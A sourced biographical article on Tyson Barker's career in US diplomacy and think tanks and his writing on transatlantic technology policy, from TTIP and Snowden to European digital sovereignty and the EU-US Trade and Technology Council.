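# Tyson Barker: his career in US diplomacy and transatlantic technology policy

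## Career from the Bertelsmann Foundation to Aspen Germany, 2008 to 2020

Tyson Barker is an American foreign-policy specialist who works on relations between the United States and Europe, especially the rules each side sets for digital technology. He has served twice in the State Department's Bureau of European and Eurasian Affairs and has otherwise worked mostly for think tanks in Washington and Berlin. He was the founding head of the technology program at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank in Berlin, and later the US deputy special representative for Ukraine's economic recovery.

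Europeans do much of their computing, searching and messaging through American companies, while the European Union writes the law on what those companies may do with European data. Disputes over these laws are also about trade and, since 2013, often about espionage too. Barker came to these issues from trade policy. He first wrote about them as an analyst, then drafted a list of joint US-European measures in 2016, and later ran programs on them in Berlin.

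| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | Medtronic, a medical-technology company | Work in the international-relations and emerging-markets division |
| 2008–2014 | Bertelsmann Foundation, Washington | Director for transatlantic relations (his last title there) |
| 2014–2015 | State Department, European bureau | Senior advisor to the assistant secretary |
| 2015–2016 | Atlantic Council, Washington | Rapporteur of a task force on digital policy; fellow |
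| Between 2015 and 2020 | Brandenburg Institute for Society and Security | Senior research fellow |
| Until 2020 | Aspen Germany, Berlin | Program director and fellow; deputy executive director |
| 2020–2023 | DGAP, Berlin | Founding head of the technology program |
| 2023–2025 | State Department, European bureau | Senior advisor; then deputy special representative for Ukraine's economic recovery |
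| After the State Department | Atlantic Council, Europe Center | Nonresident senior fellow |
| Ended by September 2026 | DGAP, center for Eastern Europe | Senior associate fellow |

The main sources for these posts are biographies that his employers and hosts published. They list his titles and duties without assessing his work, and they differ in places. The Atlantic Council's *Tyson Barker*, the latest, dates both State Department terms but omits the Bertelsmann Foundation and the Brandenburg Institute. Poetenfest Erlangen's *Tyson Barker*, a 2020 German biography written for a literary festival, omits the State Department. None of the biographies gives the year he arrived at Aspen Germany or the year he left the Bertelsmann Foundation. He probably left the foundation in 2014, because he joined in 2008, stayed six years and entered the State Department in 2014.

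### The Bertelsmann Foundation and the transatlantic trade talks

Barker earned a bachelor's degree at Columbia University and a master's at the Johns Hopkins University School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). He was a Fulbright scholar in Austria. Aspen Institute Kyiv's *Tyson Barker* also lists a Taiwan Cultural Exchange Fellowship and a Starr Foundation grant for research on China-Europe relations. He speaks German and Spanish and, according to the Atlantic Council's biography, French. At Medtronic, he looked at the needs of chronically ill patients in low- and middle-income countries.

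In 2008 Barker joined the Bertelsmann Foundation, a Washington think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe. Fair Observer's *Tyson Barker*, a biography from those years, describes his work as director for transatlantic relations, which covered the economic relationship, US-EU cooperation and tracking rising politicians on both sides of the Atlantic. It does not mention digital policy. *Diplomatic Courier*, a magazine on international affairs, put him on its list of 99 foreign-policy leaders under the age of 33. ITIF's *Tyson Barker*, a biography on the site of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, dates the listing to 2011.

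He also managed the Congressional European Parliament Initiative (CEPI), which the foundation's Washington and Brussels offices ran together. According to *Experiences from Washington impressions from Brussels*, two employees of the European Parliament pushed for the program, which began in 2009 with the foundation's help. The Lisbon Treaty was about to give the Parliament more power over EU law, and they wanted to know how Americans saw that law. CEPI took in the staff who prepare legislation rather than elected members. One participant, Astrid Dentler, advised the European People's Party, the Parliament's center-right group, on the committee for the internal market and consumer protection. An adviser at that level reads drafts and suggests amendments, so a contact in Washington could help her long before a dispute reached a minister. The program has continued since Barker left the foundation,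 which now runs it under its own name as a four-month fellowship with weekly online meetings, trips to Washington and Brussels, and a joint piece of writing at the end.

His own writing in these years dealt with US-EU summits, Congress's part in European affairs, and the Transatlantic Economic Council, which the two sides had set up in 2007 to bring their regulations closer together. From 2013 he wrote mainly about the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed agreement to lower tariffs and align regulations between the US and the EU. *TTIP and the Fifty States* (Barker, Collett and Workman, 2013) made the case for the agreement to an American audience, state by state. The three were rapporteurs for the joint study, each from one of the institutions behind it: Barker from the Bertelsmann Foundation, Anne Collett from the British Embassy in Washington and Garrett Workman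 from the Atlantic Council. The British deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg, and two US senators, the Democrat Chris Murphy and the Republican Ron Johnson, spoke at the launch on September 24, 2013, according to the Atlantic Council's recap of the event, also titled *TTIP and the Fifty States* (2013).

The headline estimate was that the agreement could create more than 740,000 American jobs, with gains in every state, and raise employment by about 0.6 percent. A consultancy, The Trade Partnership Worldwide, supplied the research and data, so the number is not Barker's own calculation. It also deserves some caution because it assumes that negotiators would reach an ambitious agreement, and because one of the three publishers was the embassy of a government that wanted the deal. The forecast could not be tested because the talks never produced an agreement. By May 2017 they were "in the freezer",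 according to *Unfreezing TTIP* (Korteweg, 2017), which argued that a pact still made strategic sense.

### The Snowden disclosures

Barker began working on digital policy through these trade talks. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how widely the agency collected electronic communications, including those of Europeans. On July 3, five days before the first round of TTIP negotiations was due to open, the Bertelsmann Foundation published Barker's brief *Blown Cover: The NSA and the Unraveling US-EU Intelligence Relationship*, on how the disclosures could endanger the talks. Workman (2013) summarized the brief for the Atlantic Council's readers that month in *Not “Just Another Free Trade Agreement”*. According to this summary, Barker described how the US and the EU differ on intelligence collection and data security, and how voters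 would react, especially in Europe.

Two older disputes illustrated the problem. One was over passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold on each traveler. The US Department of Homeland Security wanted these records for flights from Europe, and the European Parliament had approved an agreement on their transfer in April 2012. The other was over SWIFT, the company that carries payment messages between banks. The US government had been searching SWIFT's data for the financing of terrorism, which many Europeans considered a breach of EU privacy law. A 2010 agreement had temporarily settled that dispute. *Regimes Governing the Re-Use of Personal Data*, a September 2013 paper from FutureChallenges, cites Barker's brief as pessimistic about resolving either dispute after Snowden.

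The danger that Barker described in July 2013 did not stop the trade negotiations, though there were good grounds for pessimism that summer. Viviane Reding, a vice-president of the European Commission, was threatening to hold up the talks, and several parties in the European Parliament wanted to renegotiate the SWIFT agreement. The Parliament's anger mattered because it would have to approve any trade agreement. But Chancellor Angela Merkel, while demanding an explanation from Washington, asked for the talks to go ahead as planned, and the first round opened on schedule, five days after the date on Barker's brief. Korteweg blamed the talks' later stall on Donald Trump's protectionism and hostility to the EU. Korteweg also mentions a heated European debate about the trade agreement, which distrust over surveillance may have fed.

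*Blown Cover* and the fifty-states study appeared less than three months apart. The study estimates how many jobs an agreement would bring, while *Blown Cover* explains why European voters might not let their governments sign it. *Blown Cover* also anticipated Barker's work after 2015 on how two allies with different privacy and surveillance laws can share one market for data.

The Wilson Center's *Tyson Barker* lists him as a guest speaker at an event called "Lessons from the Summer of Snowden: The Hard Road Back to Trust". The event shared its title with a paper by Georg Mascolo, a German journalist, and Ben Scott of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. In the version that the New America Foundation published, *Lessons from the Summer of Snowden* argues that governments had long assumed their allies were spying on them, and that the damage came from the spying becoming public,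 which showed voters what their governments had quietly tolerated. The paper calls for a political settlement in the form of an international standard that balances liberty and security. Barker's listing as a speaker is not evidence that he shared these views.

### First State Department post, 2014 to 2015

In 2014 Barker moved into government as senior advisor to Victoria Nuland, then assistant secretary of state for European and Eurasian affairs. According to Encompass' *Tyson Barker*, on a website about European affairs, he managed her bureau's planning and strategy, speechwriting and relations with Congress.

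The staff in these roles work closely with the head of a bureau. Planners set priorities among dozens of countries, speechwriters put those priorities into public remarks, and congressional liaisons explain them to the members who vote on funding. Barker had useful experience for the congressional work because he had spent years bringing congressional staff together with their European counterparts. The bureau's region includes Russia and Ukraine, and he worked at the bureau after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, when the war in eastern Ukraine took up much of its attention.

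It is hard to say more about what he thought or achieved there, because speeches go out under the name of the official who gives them and planning papers mostly stay inside the department. The biographies give his role and duties but credit him with no particular policy.

### Cyber research and the Atlantic Council task force

After the State Department Barker turned to technology as his main subject. He became a senior research fellow at the Brandenburg Institute for Society and Security, a German security think tank with ties to the University of Potsdam, where he worked on transatlantic cybersecurity policy. (The festival biography of 2020 gives him the plainer title of *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, or research associate.)

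In 2015 and 2016 Barker was rapporteur of the Task Force on Advancing a Transatlantic Digital Agenda, which the Atlantic Council in Washington set up to work on digital policy between the US and the EU. Encompass calls it the Task Force on the Transatlantic Digital Economy. Its chairs were Carl Bildt, a former prime minister and foreign minister of Sweden, and William Kennard, a former US ambassador to the EU. Its report, *Building a Transatlantic Digital Marketplace: Twenty Steps Toward 2020*, came out in 2016. The Atlantic Council names Barker as the author, while the Lisbon Council, the Brussels think tank where he helped to present the report, calls him its rapporteur and an Atlantic Council fellow. The report's opinions are more safely read as the task force's than as Barker's own, because a rapporteur drafts text that the members have to be able to endorse.

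The report covered five areas of digital policy and proposed twenty steps that the US and the EU could begin before 2020. It had three aims: a common digital market, more trust between the two sides, and an internet that stayed open as a shared space for commerce. Among its main recommendations were these:

- a US-EU Digital Council, a standing body for digital disputes;
- closer cooperation between regulators on the two sides;
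- an end to the caps on foreign investment in telecommunications companies.

It also backed the free flow of data across the Atlantic and "multi-stakeholder" internet governance, in which companies, engineers and civic groups have a say alongside governments.

Five members of the task force declined to endorse the report. One of them explained why in ITIF's *Transatlantic Digital Cooperation Will Require Hard Debates* (2016). On net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, the member objected that the report assumed the US regulator's strict rules were correct and blamed lobbying by telephone companies for Europe's failure to copy them. The report also praised how Europe had agreed on GSM, a single standard for mobile phones. The member thought this was the wrong lesson when the EU was considering European standards for newer technology such as internet-connected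 devices. On copyright, the report opposed giving internet providers a larger role in blocking pirated material and, in the member's view, largely ignored the scale of the theft. The member also wrote that the report said too little about the threat that the EU's general data protection rules posed to Europe's own prospects in big data and machine learning.

ITIF had its own positions on all four questions, and the dissent represents the views of only one of the five. On net neutrality, American policy soon moved toward the dissenter's position when the US regulator repealed its rules in December 2017, well before the report's target year. The complaint about data protection is the most serious, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Parliament passed in the same month the dissent appeared, became the law that American technology companies in Europe had to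 plan around. A program for a common digital market needed to address what that law would cost. The dissenter acknowledged that it is hard to write a text acceptable to members from both continents, and such compromise may explain the gap.

The dissenter did not object to the Digital Council, listing it among the report's creative and useful proposals. The idea made little progress at first. Frances Burwell, an Atlantic Council vice-president who had presented the report in Brussels alongside Barker, was still arguing for it five years later, in *Proposal for a US-EU Digital Council* (Burwell 2021), published in May 2021. That September, senior US and EU officials held the first meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum on trade and technology rules with much the same purpose. Barker had helped to write an early version of the idea, though calling the forum his idea would overstate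 his role.

### Aspen Germany

Barker moved from the Brandenburg Institute to Aspen Germany, the Aspen Institute's independent German branch, which has been a think tank and convener in Berlin since 1974. He was responsible for its digital and transatlantic programs. The role suited him because he had come to technology through trade, and it continued his transatlantic work on cybersecurity at the Brandenburg Institute and on digital policy for the Atlantic Council.

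Sources differ on his title at Aspen Germany. Aspen Institute Kyiv's biography lists him as program director and fellow, while DGAP, announcing his appointment in 2020, and the Atlantic Council both call him deputy executive director and fellow. He was probably promoted, but the Erlangen festival still introduced him as program director in 2020, so the promotion may have come late or the festival may have printed an old text. All four sources describe him as leading the institute's digital work.

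The Aspen Institute Germany mainly convenes meetings, which leave less of a record than reports do. It lists among its transatlantic programs an exchange for staff of the Bundestag and the US Congress, a dialogue between German and American state legislators, and a dialogue among parliamentarians from Germany, Russia and the United States. The staff exchange closely resembles the program Barker had managed at the Bertelsmann Foundation, but the list is undated and does not link him to any of these programs.

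Barker's biography from his Bertelsmann years lists publications in outlets including *Politico*, *Foreign Policy*, the German foreign-policy journal *Internationale Politik* and *E!Sharp*, a Brussels magazine on EU affairs. His Aspen Germany biography adds *Foreign Affairs*, *The Atlantic* and *Der Spiegel*, so by then he was also reaching general readers in the United States and Germany. In 2020 he left Aspen Germany for DGAP to run its new program on technology and foreign policy.

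## The dispute over European digital sovereignty

Barker has argued about European technology mostly in magazines, mainly the Washington-based *Foreign Policy*, where his author page lists at least five articles. Two of them, from January 2020 and January 2021, are about the EU's plans for the digital economy. He also wrote two essays for *Internationale Politik Quarterly* in Berlin, one after the first meeting of the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 and one before its meeting near Paris in 2022. During his Aspen Germany years, he wrote seven pieces for *Berlin Policy Journal*, including one on Trump's first hundred days and "California Calling", on the state's influence on climate and technology policy.

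His biographies also list other outlets, such as *Foreign Affairs* and *Der Spiegel*, without giving titles or dates. ITIF's biography adds the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Financial Times* and the *National Interest*. It states that his analysis "has appeared" in these publications, which could also refer to interviews and quotations.

### A term without a settled meaning

Digital sovereignty is the aim of having Europe control, or be able to replace, the digital technology it depends on. It became an official priority when Ursula von der Leyen, before her confirmation as president of the European Commission in 2019, called for "technological sovereignty" in some critical areas. Burwell and Propp (2020) found in *The European Union and the search for digital sovereignty* that the term still had little clear definition half a year into her presidency.

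Later definitions differ on how much independence Europe needs. The Canadian Shield Institute's *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) quotes a European definition under which people, businesses and institutions can act in the digital world "without undue reliance on external actors". How much independence this requires depends on what counts as "undue". Alemanno's *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2026) asks for less independence, arguing that Europe should be able, together with partners, to choose its dependencies and shape their terms.

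### The 2020 article and Europe's record

"Europe Can't Win the Tech War It Just Started" appeared in *Foreign Policy* in January 2020, weeks after von der Leyen's Commission took office. Barker most likely wrote it alone, although one repost also names Bruce Stokes as an author. Barker's page at the magazine includes an article with the same lead photograph, of von der Leyen at the European Parliament on January 14, 2020, and a later critic who cites the article names only Barker.

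Barker observed that advocates of digital sovereignty sometimes describe the goal as giving citizens control over their data, their privacy and even their "digital destiny". Radic (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty*, credits him with this observation and also gives another common description, in which governments gain more control over digital infrastructure within their borders.

These two goals call for different policies. A law that lets people move or delete their data gives them more control without creating a European cloud company. A government that moves its records to a European cloud gains some independence from Washington, but its citizens may gain no new rights. Radic thinks the government-centered version is hard to reconcile with any liberal or democratic idea of sovereignty.

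Two years later, Barker (2022) gave a fuller account of Europe's difficulties in *Achtung, Technologie-Lücke!* ("Beware, technology gap!"), a German essay in the magazine *Internationale Politik*. He went back to 1966, when Europe depended on IBM and European leaders who feared American technology called for a European technology community. By 2022, Google handled about 91 percent of European internet searches, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the European cloud market. Barker named three events that had damaged European trust but done little to reduce American dominance: the Snowden disclosures, Trump's election in 2016, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

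His main example was Gaia-X, a Franco-German project to connect cloud providers under common European rules. Its founders kept non-European companies out of the leadership, but many of the German and French companies involved had partnerships with large American companies. Critics abroad called the project protectionist, while some Europeans called it a Trojan horse for foreign companies. It could become either a set of open market rules, as German tradition favored, or a French-style industrial policy. Leaving that choice open had helped start the project, but Barker thought it was becoming a weakness. Deutsche Telekom, the main German force behind Gaia-X, announced a "sovereign cloud" with Google. Shortly afterward, on the eve of the second Gaia-X summit, the large French participant Scaleway announced that it was leaving the project.

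He expected the same trouble over semiconductors. Europe's share of world production had fallen from 44 percent in 1990 to 8 percent, and the EU wanted 20 percent by 2030. Bosch and Infineon wanted to start with the larger, older types of chip used in cars and machines, while others wanted the most advanced ones. Barker thought Europe needed both. European companies could largely make the older types, but the newest would require foreign manufacturers. For both chips and cloud services, the EU had to decide whether an industry on European soil and under European rules was enough, or whether it also wanted to build European champions.

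Barker also listed political obstacles. Governments had carried out earlier industrial policies poorly, and demand for the results was uncertain. Calls for tighter budgets were growing in Berlin just as the new spending began. The EU has no strong central executive and no common defense industry to push experiments forward, and its more advanced members might not want to pay for factories in other countries. These obstacles are good reasons to expect slow progress, though they do not prove that Europe must fail. Barker thought the Trade and Technology Council could help by giving European companies access to American capital and markets.

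### The platform laws of 2021

Barker was much more favorable to European regulation in *2021 Is the Year the Internet Gets Rewritten*, which *Foreign Policy* published on January 19, 2021, 13 days after the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook and Twitter had locked Trump's accounts within days of the attack. Stripe and PayPal stopped processing payments for Trump material, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. To Barker, this showed how much power a few companies had over public debate and how opaquely and inconsistently they used it. He also thought the companies were nervous because they saw new rules coming.

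The European Commission had just proposed two laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) dealt mainly with content and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) with market power. Barker described the drafts as follows:

| Draft law | Main targets | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Platforms with over 45 million users, about a tenth of Europe's population | Remove illegal content under clear rules; disclose more about targeted advertising; open algorithms to researchers | 6% of annual turnover |
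| DMA | "Gatekeepers" that other businesses need in order to reach customers | Limit the use of data across services; curb favoring of their own products; give business partners access to their data | 10% of annual turnover |

He liked that a company's duties grew with its size, and noted that the EU was not proposing to break anyone up. Central enforcement from Brussels would also stop companies from picking a friendly national regulator, such as Ireland's. In his view, older regulation, designed for factories, was too slow for internet companies. The drafts replaced it with constant supervision involving regulators, researchers and civic groups.

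The article also considered the drawbacks. Large platforms can limit incitement and conspiracy theories when they act responsibly. If users scattered to networks such as Parler and Gab, each with its own audience, radicalization could get worse.

Barker wrote that Democratic control of Washington might allow the United States and Europe to converge on rules for large technology companies, though he made no explicit demand of the US government. He pointed to an antitrust report from the House of Representatives and to the debate over Section 230, the law that shields American platforms from liability for what their users post. He expected the two European drafts to take perhaps more than two years to pass. The EU adopted both in the fall of 2022, slightly sooner than he expected.

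Barker's tone toward Brussels had clearly changed since January 2020, but the two articles are compatible, because Europe can write good law and still build poor cloud services. In the first, he doubted that Europe could win a contest over technology, while the second was about rules for companies that had already won it. He probably came to expect more from regulation, because he wrote that the DMA could bring a "massive and democratizing power rebalance", though he called its consequences unclear.

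### The case for sovereignty

Supporters of digital sovereignty reply that Europe's laws will count for little if it has no technology of its own. In a 2020 essay collection, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a pan-European think tank, wrote that "referees do not win the game" and argued that the EU had to become a technological power itself. ECFR said Europe had missed the first wave of digital technology but had an advantage in parts of the next, such as edge computing, which processes data close to the devices that produce it. It also conceded that EU members had no common position on technology, which was one of the weaknesses Barker saw in Gaia-X.

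Supporters worry mainly that a foreign supplier is subject to a foreign government. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so a European data center does not remove this risk if an American company runs it. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French consent. He said he could not, according to testimony quoted by the House of Lords Library.

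A government could also use its companies to cut Europeans off from digital services. *Foreign Policy*'s *Europe Is Decoupling From U.S. Tech* (2026) reported European fears that Trump might disrupt these services, or threaten to, to win concessions. None of the researchers, officials and experts interviewed thought this far-fetched. Regulation offers little protection because Washington may want to change the laws themselves. *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* argues that the US already uses Europe's dependence to press for changes in EU rules and to influence its domestic politics.

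Supporters of digital sovereignty can accept much of what Barker wrote about Europe's weaknesses and still want alternatives. Alemanno argues that Europe needs enough capacity, of its own or from partners, to keep working and to bargain if a supplier turns hostile, but does not have to match Amazon or Google in every area.

Radic doubts that Europe can afford even this. He argues that Europe relies on American technology because it has not produced credible substitutes, and he describes Gaia-X as a costly bureaucratic tangle. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European. He puts the investment Europe needs at about €800 billion, citing the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank. Money spent on copying services that already exist at competitive prices cannot go toward fixing the causes of slow growth, such as heavy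 regulation and an unfinished single market. *Has Europe Lost Both the Battle and War over Its Digital Future?*, from the American think tank CSIS, was gloomier still and argued that Europe had lost the contest over industrial data as well as the one to create large technology companies.

The two sides disagree less about the law than this suggests. Radic accepts that the CLOUD Act creates a real conflict and that defense systems, critical infrastructure and truly sensitive data need strict safeguards. But he considers this a manageable problem between allies, since the United States is Europe's security guarantor and largest export market. Supporters of digital sovereignty think the alliance itself has become unreliable. A broad program of European alternatives is expensive insurance against an unlikely event if Radic is right about Washington, but if he is wrong, the price of a cloud contract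 is a poor measure of what a government would lose if its service were cut off.

### The argument after 2025

Barker's doubts about European capacity have proved better founded than his hopes for agreement with Washington. By 2026, after six years of official talk about sovereignty, Europe's dependence on digital imports largely remained. Blancato reported that year in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* that Europe imports over 80 percent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States.

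In his 2022 essay, Barker described American policy on privacy, platform power and surveillance as moving closer to European rules, but the convergence he hoped for did not last. By April 2025, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman were warning in *The Brewing Transatlantic Tech War* that Europe would build "technological fortifications" if US companies kept siding with a government hostile to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that few Europeans would still call the White House a like-minded partner. This weakens the part of the case against sovereignty that relies on Washington's goodwill.

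A dispute over AI models gave Europeans another reason to worry in June 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its models. According to China Daily (2026), the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models. Two weeks later, Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the United States had shown it could use an AI "kill switch".

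On June 3, the Commission had presented its Technological Sovereignty Package as its answer to the dependence problem. The package covers semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, according to the European Commission's *Strengthening Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026). It includes two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, as well as an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in energy. The European Parliament debated the package on June 16, according to AK EUROPA's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*. Neither law could take effect until the Parliament and the member states' governments had negotiated the text, according to EUbusiness' *EU pushes for leadership in artificial intelligence, cloud computing*.

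The package's headline figures are an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centers by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and very large AI computing centers. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for money the EU hopes to mobilize, including from outside public budgets. The package is therefore evidence that the Commission accepts the case for European capacity, but not yet that Europe can build it.

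In 2022, Barker raised the question of whether European soil and rules are enough. The package leans toward the view that the operator's identity also matters. In *Europe’s New Rules, Everyone Else’s Problem*, Schoemaker describes "sovereignty tiers" that steer sensitive public data toward trusted providers, and objects that this puts a vendor's nationality ahead of accountability and public benefit.

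The complaints come from two groups with contracts at stake and resemble those Barker recorded about Gaia-X. CISPE, a trade body for European cloud companies, fears loopholes that would let the large American companies continue as before, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*. Heiber (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, says Europe is shutting American companies out of sensitive cloud work and damaging the partnership behind transatlantic security.

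Barker's own position has also changed. In November 2025, Radic was still citing Barker's 2020 article against sovereignty. Seven months later, *Christ & Company Interview* (2026) appeared the day before the Commission's package. In it, Barker told eco, the German internet industry association, that "regulation alone is not enough". He wanted governments to favor European digital infrastructure in their purchasing, through targeted support instead of rigid rules. He also called for investment in European companies and more industrial policy in technology and defense.

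Barker gave much the same reason as the supporters of sovereignty, that states were using technology companies to exploit other countries' dependence. He pointed to cloud services at the International Criminal Court and internet connections in Ukraine. This was a considerable change from "Europe Can't Win", although he still put more emphasis on having alternatives than on doing without foreign suppliers. By then he was director of digital economy at Christ & Company, a Berlin consultancy. He described its work as helping technology companies shape regulation and win the state as a major customer, so the policy he recommended would also suit its clients.

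He singled out quantum computing, fusion energy and health technology, and did not propose to rebuild everything that Europe buys from America. He said Germany still had world-class companies in those three fields, but warned that it had once had them in computers, solar energy and robotics too. Bob Hancké and Angela Garcia Calvo had made a similar case for backing future growth areas over fields where Europe is already behind, according to LSE's *Can Europe achieve digital sovereignty?* (2025). Focusing on a few technologies answers part of Radic's objection about cost, but governments would still have to guess which ones will matter.

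### Artificial intelligence

Barker has written and spoken about AI mainly as a source of national power. In one of his *Berlin Policy Journal* pieces, he recommended setting up a digital ministry and thinking about the military use of AI. In the DGAP report *Europe's Capacity to Act in the Global Tech Race*, Sahin and Barker (2021) placed the US and China ahead in technology generally and warned that other countries might have to choose between them. In a guest lecture at the University of Erfurt, he listed AI and cloud computing among the general-purpose technologies changing geopolitics.

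Barker made his most specific proposal in August 2022, while the EU was negotiating its AI law. Research Professional News' *Calls for EU to focus more on AI competition* (2022) reported that he called for a "European Security Commission on AI" and urged the EU to talk more about power and relations with other states, "beyond ethics and rules". He has no known published statement on preventing advanced AI systems from escaping human control.

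## Leading DGAP's technology program, 2020 to 2023

On October 5, 2020, Barker became head of DGAP's new Technology and Global Affairs Program. Daniela Schwarzer, the think tank's director at the time, thought technology would do much to shape international affairs and wanted to give policymakers research-based advice on it. The program's remit included data policy, internet governance, disinformation and international cybersecurity. Schwarzer also hoped to expand DGAP's consulting in these areas.

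Two years later, Barker thanked five current and ten former members of the program's team in *A German Digital Grand Strategy* (Barker and Hagebölling, 2022), a long report on German technology policy. He wrote it with David Hagebölling, a DGAP fellow with experience in the German foreign and economics ministries. The Open Society Initiative for Europe, part of the financier George Soros's foundation network, funded the report, and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam gave academic support.

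The program changed its name around this time. The title page of the German edition, *Eine digitale Grand Strategy für Deutschland* (Barker and Hagebölling, 2022), lists Barker as head of "Technologie und Außenpolitik", while the biography inside and the English edition still use the old name. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, gives the new name in English as "Technology and Foreign Policy".

### The case for the Trade and Technology Council

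Barker's main cause at DGAP was the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). He wrote about it before it started, in the working paper *The Hidden G2 for Democratic Tech Governance is the EU-US Relationship*. He called the US and the EU a "hidden G2" because they had enough market size, industrial strength and regulatory power to set the terms on which democracies govern technology.

The United States and the European Union set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) at their June 2021 summit. The US secretaries of state and commerce, the US trade representative and two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission led it, and ten working groups did the detailed work. In *TTC Lift-off* (2021), dated September 30, the day after the first meeting, Barker saw the council as "the embryonic basis for a Euro-Atlantic tech alliance". He expected it to have three main tasks: making the supply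 of semiconductors more secure, controlling who could obtain sensitive technology, and bringing technical standards and regulation closer together.

On semiconductors, he described three levels of ambition. At the lowest, the two sides would share information about supply chains and promise not to cut each other off. At the middle level, they would link their research centers, such as the one in Albany, New York, with Imec in Belgium and Fraunhofer in Germany. At the highest, companies from both sides would form consortia covering every stage from design to production, so that neither side could easily do without the other. Barker called this "strategic interdependence". He thought the lowest level was most likely in the short term but the highest might prove most attractive.

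Barker wanted officials to share intelligence and other details of individual export and investment cases involving sensitive technology, perhaps through a joint EU-NATO unit. He also suggested that the White House issue orders modeled on the EU's voluntary codes against hate speech and disinformation, so that American platforms could choose to bind themselves to similar rules at home.

The introduction to his next essay on the council, *The Systemic Partnership* (2022), calls the larger goal a "Euro-Atlantic Operating System" for democratic technology governance. Barker does not define the phrase, but his examples suggest a common layer of rules, standards and controls beneath each side's own laws. He thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made such a system more urgent and easier to agree on.

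Some parts of it were taking shape as he wrote. In March 2022 the two sides had announced a breakthrough in their long dispute over American surveillance and the transfer of European data. In April more than 60 countries had signed a declaration in favor of an open internet based on human rights, though Barker noted that India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia had not.

He proposed several additions:

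- a committee to coordinate export controls, modeled on CoCom, through which Western countries restricted sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War;
- a shared reserve of critical minerals such as lithium and cobalt, which governments would fill when supplies were plentiful;
- money for secure communication tools and satellite links for people whose governments cut them off from the global internet;
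- a version of Gaia-X, the European cloud project, that included the United States, Japan and other non-European countries.

Barker also saw that the council had weak political support inside the EU. France had tried to postpone the Pittsburgh meeting after Australia canceled a French submarine contract in favor of a pact with the US and Britain, and Germany had tacitly backed the French. Without both countries' support, Barker wrote, the Commission could not negotiate with Washington as an equal. It was also unclear what roles the European Parliament and Congress would play.

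The Commission's own limits on the talks were another weakness. It did not want the council to revive TTIP, the failed trade agreement, or to become an alliance against China. It also ruled out using the council to negotiate a new data-transfer agreement or the EU laws then before the Parliament. American technology companies cared most about those two subjects and asked what the council was for. Some Europeans, meanwhile, might suspect that officials and companies were using it to weaken EU law in secret. Barker called this idea "patently baseless" but feared that it could spread, as opposition to TTIP had. He urged negotiators to explain themselves to parliaments, civic groups and the press.

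After the Trade and Technology Council's first meeting, Barker moderated a DGAP discussion with two Commission officials and Peter Harrell of the White House National Security Council. He also discussed the meeting with Frances Burwell, his former Atlantic Council colleague, on a Center for a New American Security podcast, *The Trade and Technology Council, with Tyson Barker and Frances Burwell* (2021).

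### What the council achieved

The council's clearest success was on export controls against Russia. After the invasion, the US applied its Foreign Direct Product Rule to all of Russia, restricting sales of foreign-made goods that depended on American technology, including semiconductors. European governments needed exemptions to protect their companies, and officials who already knew each other from the council's export-control group worked these out quickly. In the 2022 essay, Barker wrote that the process took about ten days when it could have taken six weeks, making it roughly a month faster. But in a later paper, *Rethinking Democratic Tech Governance in the Euro-Atlantic*, he put the time saved at six to eight weeks.

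That paper, which he finished in 2023, is his fullest assessment of the council and more critical than the essays. Work on technical standards had moved slowly except in AI, where the two sides had agreed on a plan for common terms and ways to measure risk. They had promised a joint alternative to Chinese infrastructure in poorer countries but had started only modest projects in Jamaica and Kenya. Barker blamed the pressure to announce something at every twice-yearly meeting, which crowded out work that needed more time. Few people outside government took part, and even policy specialists knew little about the council.

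Even so, he credited the council with building enough trust among officials to "subtly dismantle" all four of the Commission's limits. He pointed to a December 2022 statement that openly named China, and argued that the new data-transfer agreement would not have been possible without the council. The China example is convincing. The claim about data is harder to test, since the negotiations took place elsewhere, and he gave no example of the council shaping pending EU law. It also fits poorly with his 2021 assurance that fears of such negotiations were baseless.

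Skeptics thought the council had achieved little beyond its success on Russia. On the day of its third meeting, in December 2022, former White House economic official Clete Willems wrote in *The US and EU need a sturdier structure* (Willems, 2022) that it had "yielded little else of significant value". He complained that it had prevented neither American tax credits that favored electric cars assembled in North America nor European digital rules that he considered discriminatory. He cited reports that the ministers had spent just 45 minutes that day on the car dispute. Barfield (2024), in *The Trade and Technology Council*, called the council's influence on other technology and trade policy "marginal". The US had passed its green subsidies with little thought for European industry, and the EU had gone ahead with its platform and AI laws.

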